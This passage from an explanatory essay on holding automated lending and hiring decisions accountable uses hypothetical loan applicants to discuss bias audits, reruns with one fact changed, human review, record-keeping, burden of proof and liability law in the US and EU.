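That is about 576 for a margin of 1 point, and four times as many for half a point.

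A three-point difference on an average score of 600 would lead to about 140 more refusals among 10,000 women than among 10,000 men with the same explained parts.

Many audits would miss this gap because they compare only outcomes. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an annual independent bias audit. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the group selected most often. At Ana's bank, approval rates would be about 79% for women and 80.5% for men, a ratio of 0.98. American hiring guidelines traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so the bank would pass easily. With 400 files for each sex, the margin of error for the difference in approval rates would be about 5.5 percentage points, far too wide to detect a difference of 1.4 points.

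Measuring the residual directly is a much more sensitive test, but the auditor needs the explained part of each score and each applicant's sex. Doshi-Velez and Kortz argue that the law must let companies collect sensitive personal information such as sex for testing and forbid any other use of it.

If the auditor found that the residual averaged zero for both men and women, that wouldn't clear the bank in Ben's case. The residual could still take 10 points from women with low incomes and add 10 for women with high ones, which would cancel out in the average. Even if no group lost out, Ben's −15 could be noise. Finding a gap between men and women would also prove little about individuals. If the bank added 3 points to every woman's score to close the gap, the decision would change only for women who had scored at least 547 but less than 550. Doshi-Velez and Kortz conclude that statistical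 evidence can't establish blame or innocence for a particular decision.

Audits also need someone to check them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 ineffective. The city agency had found one problem in the 32 published bias audits it reviewed. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

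### Changing one fact and running the model again

Rerunning the model with one detail changed can provide evidence about one person, which a group average can't do. Doshi-Velez and Kortz say if the rerun shows that race played an improper part in a refusal, the law requires no further explanation of the model. Kroll and colleagues would even let a lender include the test in a zero-knowledge proof, to show that changing an applicant's recorded gender leaves the score unchanged.

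That proof would be true but misleading for Ana's bank, whose model has no entry for sex. The residual could still lower women's scores through combinations of income and savings that are more common among women.

In July 2025 the student-loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, according to the office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The office alleged that Earnest had a "Knockout Rule" that automatically refused applicants because of their immigration status. Anyone able to change the immigration status on an application and rerun it could have found such a rule in minutes.

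Earnest's model also used the average default rate at an applicant's college. The office alleged that this was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. American lenders may not use race as an input, so the model presumably had no entry for race that investigators could change to test its effect, and they had to compare groups instead.

The state also alleged that Earnest hadn't tested its models for such effects, had trained them on arbitrary human decisions, and had sent inaccurate refusal notices. Earnest settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. Under the settlement, it must drop the immigration rule and the college default rate, and report regularly on its compliance. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* describes the settlement as one of several state actions taken after federal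 enforcers pulled back.

The Attorney General's office could object to these practices without an explanation of everything else in the model. Earnest could also remedy them easily by deleting a named variable. If the office found a 3-point gap in the residual of Ana's bank, the bank would have no variable to delete and would have to retrain the model or stop using the residual.

### Sending close cases to a loan officer

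Ben missed the threshold by 5 points, and the residual can raise or lower a score by as much as 15. The bank could send everyone who scores less than 15 points from the threshold to a loan officer. Under the earlier bell-curve assumptions, that would be about 14% of applicants.

A regulator who saw only the final scores would have to ask for a review of everyone within 15 points of the threshold, which at half an hour per file would take 700 hours for every 10,000 applicants. The bank knows each applicant's residual, so it can pick out the 190 or so whom it refused only because of the residual, and reviewing their files would take 95 hours.

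The officer couldn't explain the −15 either, but could check the file, ask Ben for more information, and decide on grounds the bank can state and defend. This helps only if officers are willing to overrule the model.

Sometimes people have no time to check a decision. The American health insurer Cigna reportedly let its doctors deny claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag*. Nobody can assess a medical claim that quickly. In experiments Buijsman describes, people had time, but some ignored good advice and others seemed to put in less effort when the tool was more accurate.

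*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) provides more encouraging evidence from real decisions at a Pennsylvania child-welfare hotline, where a software fault had given staff some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and the family's records, which probably helped them notice when a score didn't fit.

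Ben's officer would start with the same three facts as the model, so rereading the file is unlikely to help. The officer needs to be able to ask for more information, and should probably form a view before seeing the score. The bank could test whether its reviews work by mixing in invented files with deliberately wrong scores. If officers corrected only 2 out of 40 of these, the bank couldn't honestly tell a regulator that people were checking its close decisions.

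### Keeping enough to run the decision again

All these checks depend on records. To reproduce Ben's 545, the bank needs his file as it stood that day, the threshold and the exact version of the model. Doshi-Velez and Kortz point out that a doctor can often explain a diagnosis later without having planned to, while software keeps no records unless someone designs it to. Kroll and colleagues add that some models update themselves after every decision, so the current version may not reproduce last week's result.

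The second lender's decisions also depend partly on chance. Its language model refused Ana in 27 of 30 runs, so a single rerun might approve her, and nobody could tell from that whether the lender had recorded the first result honestly. Kroll and colleagues recommend that software take all its random choices from one saved starting number, called a seed. An examiner with the seed and the same model could replay the original run. If the lender rents its model, it also needs the supplier to keep the old version.

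In the United States, Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep a consumer's application and the recorded information they used to evaluate it for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. The regulation doesn't expressly mention keeping a working copy of the model. The EU AI Act's logging rules, in Chapter III, won't apply to credit scoring until December 2027.

A regulator can reconstruct a decision to find out whether a human took part in it, as an Austrian case shows. A consumer applied online to the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft, which confirmed the application and then rejected it within about a minute. The data-protection blog datenschutz notizen reports that the Austrian authority reconstructed the process and found that no human had taken part in the rejection.

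The authority decided in September 2025 that a score from the credit agency KSV1870 had been decisive. It prohibited KSV1870 from scoring this consumer for automated decisions without their consent. It let the supplier keep automating its contracts, but found that both companies had told the consumer too little. The authority did not need to know why the score was low to make these decisions.

### Who has to prove what

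If nobody can find out why Ben's residual was −15, a lawsuit may depend on who has the burden of proof. Normally Ben would have to produce some evidence of wrongdoing before the bank had to answer. Doshi-Velez and Kortz note that in American disputes over jobs, housing and jury selection, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one race or sex can be enough to make the decision-maker explain itself. They add that if a party failed to keep evidence it should have kept, courts can assume the evidence would have hurt that party's case.

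American borrowers have less help of this kind since Regulation B dropped its effects test in July 2026. Some states have added protection for workers. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 prohibits the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and requires employers to give notice when they use AI in those decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

In the EU, a 2004 directive on equal treatment of men and women in access to goods and services shifts the burden of proof to the defendant once a complainant establishes facts that suggest discrimination. The auditor's 3-point gap might be such a fact. The bank would then have to prove that it hadn't discriminated, which would be difficult if it couldn't say what the residual depended on.

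A directive proposed in 2022 would have taken the EU further. It would have let courts presume that an AI system had caused the harm unless the defendant proved otherwise, and order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. In December, a parliamentary committee voted overwhelmingly against suing over the withdrawal, and Bertuzzi (2025) thought the vote had probably ended the plan for good. Claims based on fault therefore depend on each country's law, according to Baker McKenzie.

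Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* explains that a companion law survived. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, including software, even if they weren't at fault. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it won't help someone whose only harm is being refused a loan.

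Ben's best claim for compensation may be under the GDPR. If he shows that the bank broke the regulation and that this harmed him, the bank can escape liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible. But the unexplained part of the decision isn't a breach in itself, so he would still have to find one.

Strict liability, where a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, would make explanations unnecessary. Doshi-Velez and Kortz note that American law uses it for badly designed products because manufacturers can test them better than customers can. Strict liability fits lending poorly, since banks are entitled to refuse people and many refusals are right.

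Lawmakers could instead shift the burden only when the residual alone causes a refusal. The bank would have to show that the residual improved its predictions and didn't disadvantage a protected group. If it couldn't, it would have to decide the application on the explained part, and Ben would get his loan.

### What Ben can do for himself

Ben can use some of these checks on his own, but the strongest versions need powers that only a regulator or court has.

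| | What Ben can use | What takes a regulator or court |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of procedure | A check that the bank applied its committed model to his file | Opening the model and judging whether it is lawful |
| Outcome audit | Published results, as grounds for suspicion | Other people's scores, and an order to change the model |
| Rerun with one fact changed | Evidence about his own refusal, if the bank answers his questions | As many reruns as the investigation needs |
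| Human review | A fresh decision | Records of how often officers overrule the model |
| Logs | A copy of his own data | The saved model |
| Burden of proof | A claim that he can start with less evidence | An order to disclose evidence or pay compensation |

Much of what the right-hand column lists could happen without Ben knowing, which is why Huang and Grote object to relying on experts alone. When an auditor averages results over 800 files, Ben's case contributes at most one number, so his bank could pass every audit even if his complaint was correct.

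But individuals often start collective checks and supply the evidence for them. The Austrian authority acted on complaints that the privacy group noyb initiated. In separate work on another credit agency, CRIF, noyb coordinated requests from 2,440 people for their own data, which let it evaluate more than 40,000 records of queries about them. It needed their data to see the wider pattern, which none of them could have seen in their own file. Ben's bank could make such checks easier by telling each applicant when the residual alone had caused a refusal.

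For this to work, complaints have to reach someone who can act on them. DLA Piper reports that when the New York Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about automated hiring tools, 75% never reached the agency responsible. The person who complains also needs a result. If a regulator only used Ben's complaint to improve the model for later applicants, Ben would still have no loan. The regulator would also have to make the bank reconsider his application and tell him the decision.
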